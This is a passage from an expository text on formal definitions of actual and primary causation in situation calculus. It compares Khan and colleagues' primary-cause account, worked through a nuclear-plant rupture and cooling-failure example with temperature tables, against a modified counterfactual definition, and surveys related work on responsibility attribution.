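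*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) illustrates this with a nuclear power plant. Its cooling system fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order. The repair is an indirect cause, because only a working system can fail. The first failure is also an indirect cause, because only a broken system can be repaired.

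Under the modified definition, the second failure is a cause and the repair isn't. Without the repair, the system would have stayed out of order after the first failure, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change that. Few people would say that a repair caused a breakdown, though an investigator reconstructing the full history might want to include the repair among the causes.

Khan and colleagues extend the idea of a primary cause to quantities that change continuously. In their main example, a pipe at the plant ruptures at 5 seconds and the cooling system fails at 15 seconds. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds and repairs the pipe at 26 seconds. The core starts at −50 degrees. It heats by 35 degrees a second while only the pipe is ruptured, 55 while only the cooling system is down, and 100 while both are.

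| | Core temperature after 26 seconds |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1,400 |
| No cooling failure | 685 |
| No rupture | 555 |
| Neither | −50 |

To find the primary cause of the core reaching a given temperature, they first identify the heating condition in force when the core reached that temperature for good, then the action that brought about that condition. In their example, the core reaches 1,000 degrees after 22 seconds, when both faults are present. The cooling failure was the second fault to occur, so it is the primary cause. The radiation measurement is the last action before the core reaches 1,000 degrees, but it has no effect on the heating.

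We can compare this with the modified definition by varying the temperature threshold. The model for that definition has one variable for each fault and one for whether the core is at or above the threshold after 26 seconds.

| Temperature | Modified definition | Primary cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | rupture and cooling failure are each a cause | cooling failure |
| 600 | rupture is a cause, cooling failure is not | cooling failure |
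| 500 | rupture and cooling failure are a joint cause | cooling failure |
| 200 | rupture and cooling failure are a joint cause | rupture |

The first three rows repeat the pattern of the two companies that polluted a river. At 600 degrees, the two approaches give opposite answers. The rupture alone would have heated the core to 600 degrees and the cooling failure alone would not have, so only preventing the rupture would have helped. But the core was at 300 degrees when the cooling failed, and the combined heating took it past 600 three seconds later.

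The difference comes partly from how the calculus describes heating. It treats "rupture only", "cooling failure only" and "both" as separate conditions, like the variables that recorded how the forest fire started. If we add these conditions to the causal model, we can hold "rupture only" fixed at false after 15 seconds. If we then remove the cooling failure, the core stays at 300 degrees, so the cooling failure becomes a cause under the modified definition too.

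At 200 degrees, the calculus works better than the simple causal model. The core reached that temperature after about 12 seconds, before the cooling failed, so the rupture took effect first, as Suzy's rock did. The simple model leaves out the timing and would need more variables to give the same answer.

Khan and colleagues also offer a modified but-for test. They replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing. If the effect still occurs, they find the new primary cause and repeat the process. They prove that eventually either the effect disappears or the history becomes impossible, unless one of the heating conditions was present from the start. At 600 degrees, they have to remove both the cooling failure and the rupture, which makes the history impossible because nobody can repair an intact pipe.

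This test is much weaker than AC2, because removing both faults doesn't show that the cooling failure made any difference. Khan and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't prove the definition correct, since it would still hold if they simply defined the cause as the last action that had any effect. Their account also covers only one action at a time, and they leave indirect causes of continuous change for later work.

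In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025, revised May 2026), Liu and Belle find Batusov and Soutchanski's account intuitively appealing but note that it doesn't define causes counterfactually, so they propose a definition that does.

Karimian, Khan and Lesperance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, allow several agents to move at once, so overdetermination can arise as well as preemption. They combine responsibility for causing an outcome with strategic responsibility, which concerns what an agent could have ensured or prevented. They also prove that the causal, strategic and combined notions don't always identify the same agents as responsible.

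The car example shows that one of the first two can hold without the other under Halpern's definition. The detection system's signal caused there to be no collision, but the system could not have guaranteed a collision by staying silent, because the driver might have braked. The reverse can't happen with a single move, because if an agent had a move that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, its actual move was a but-for cause.
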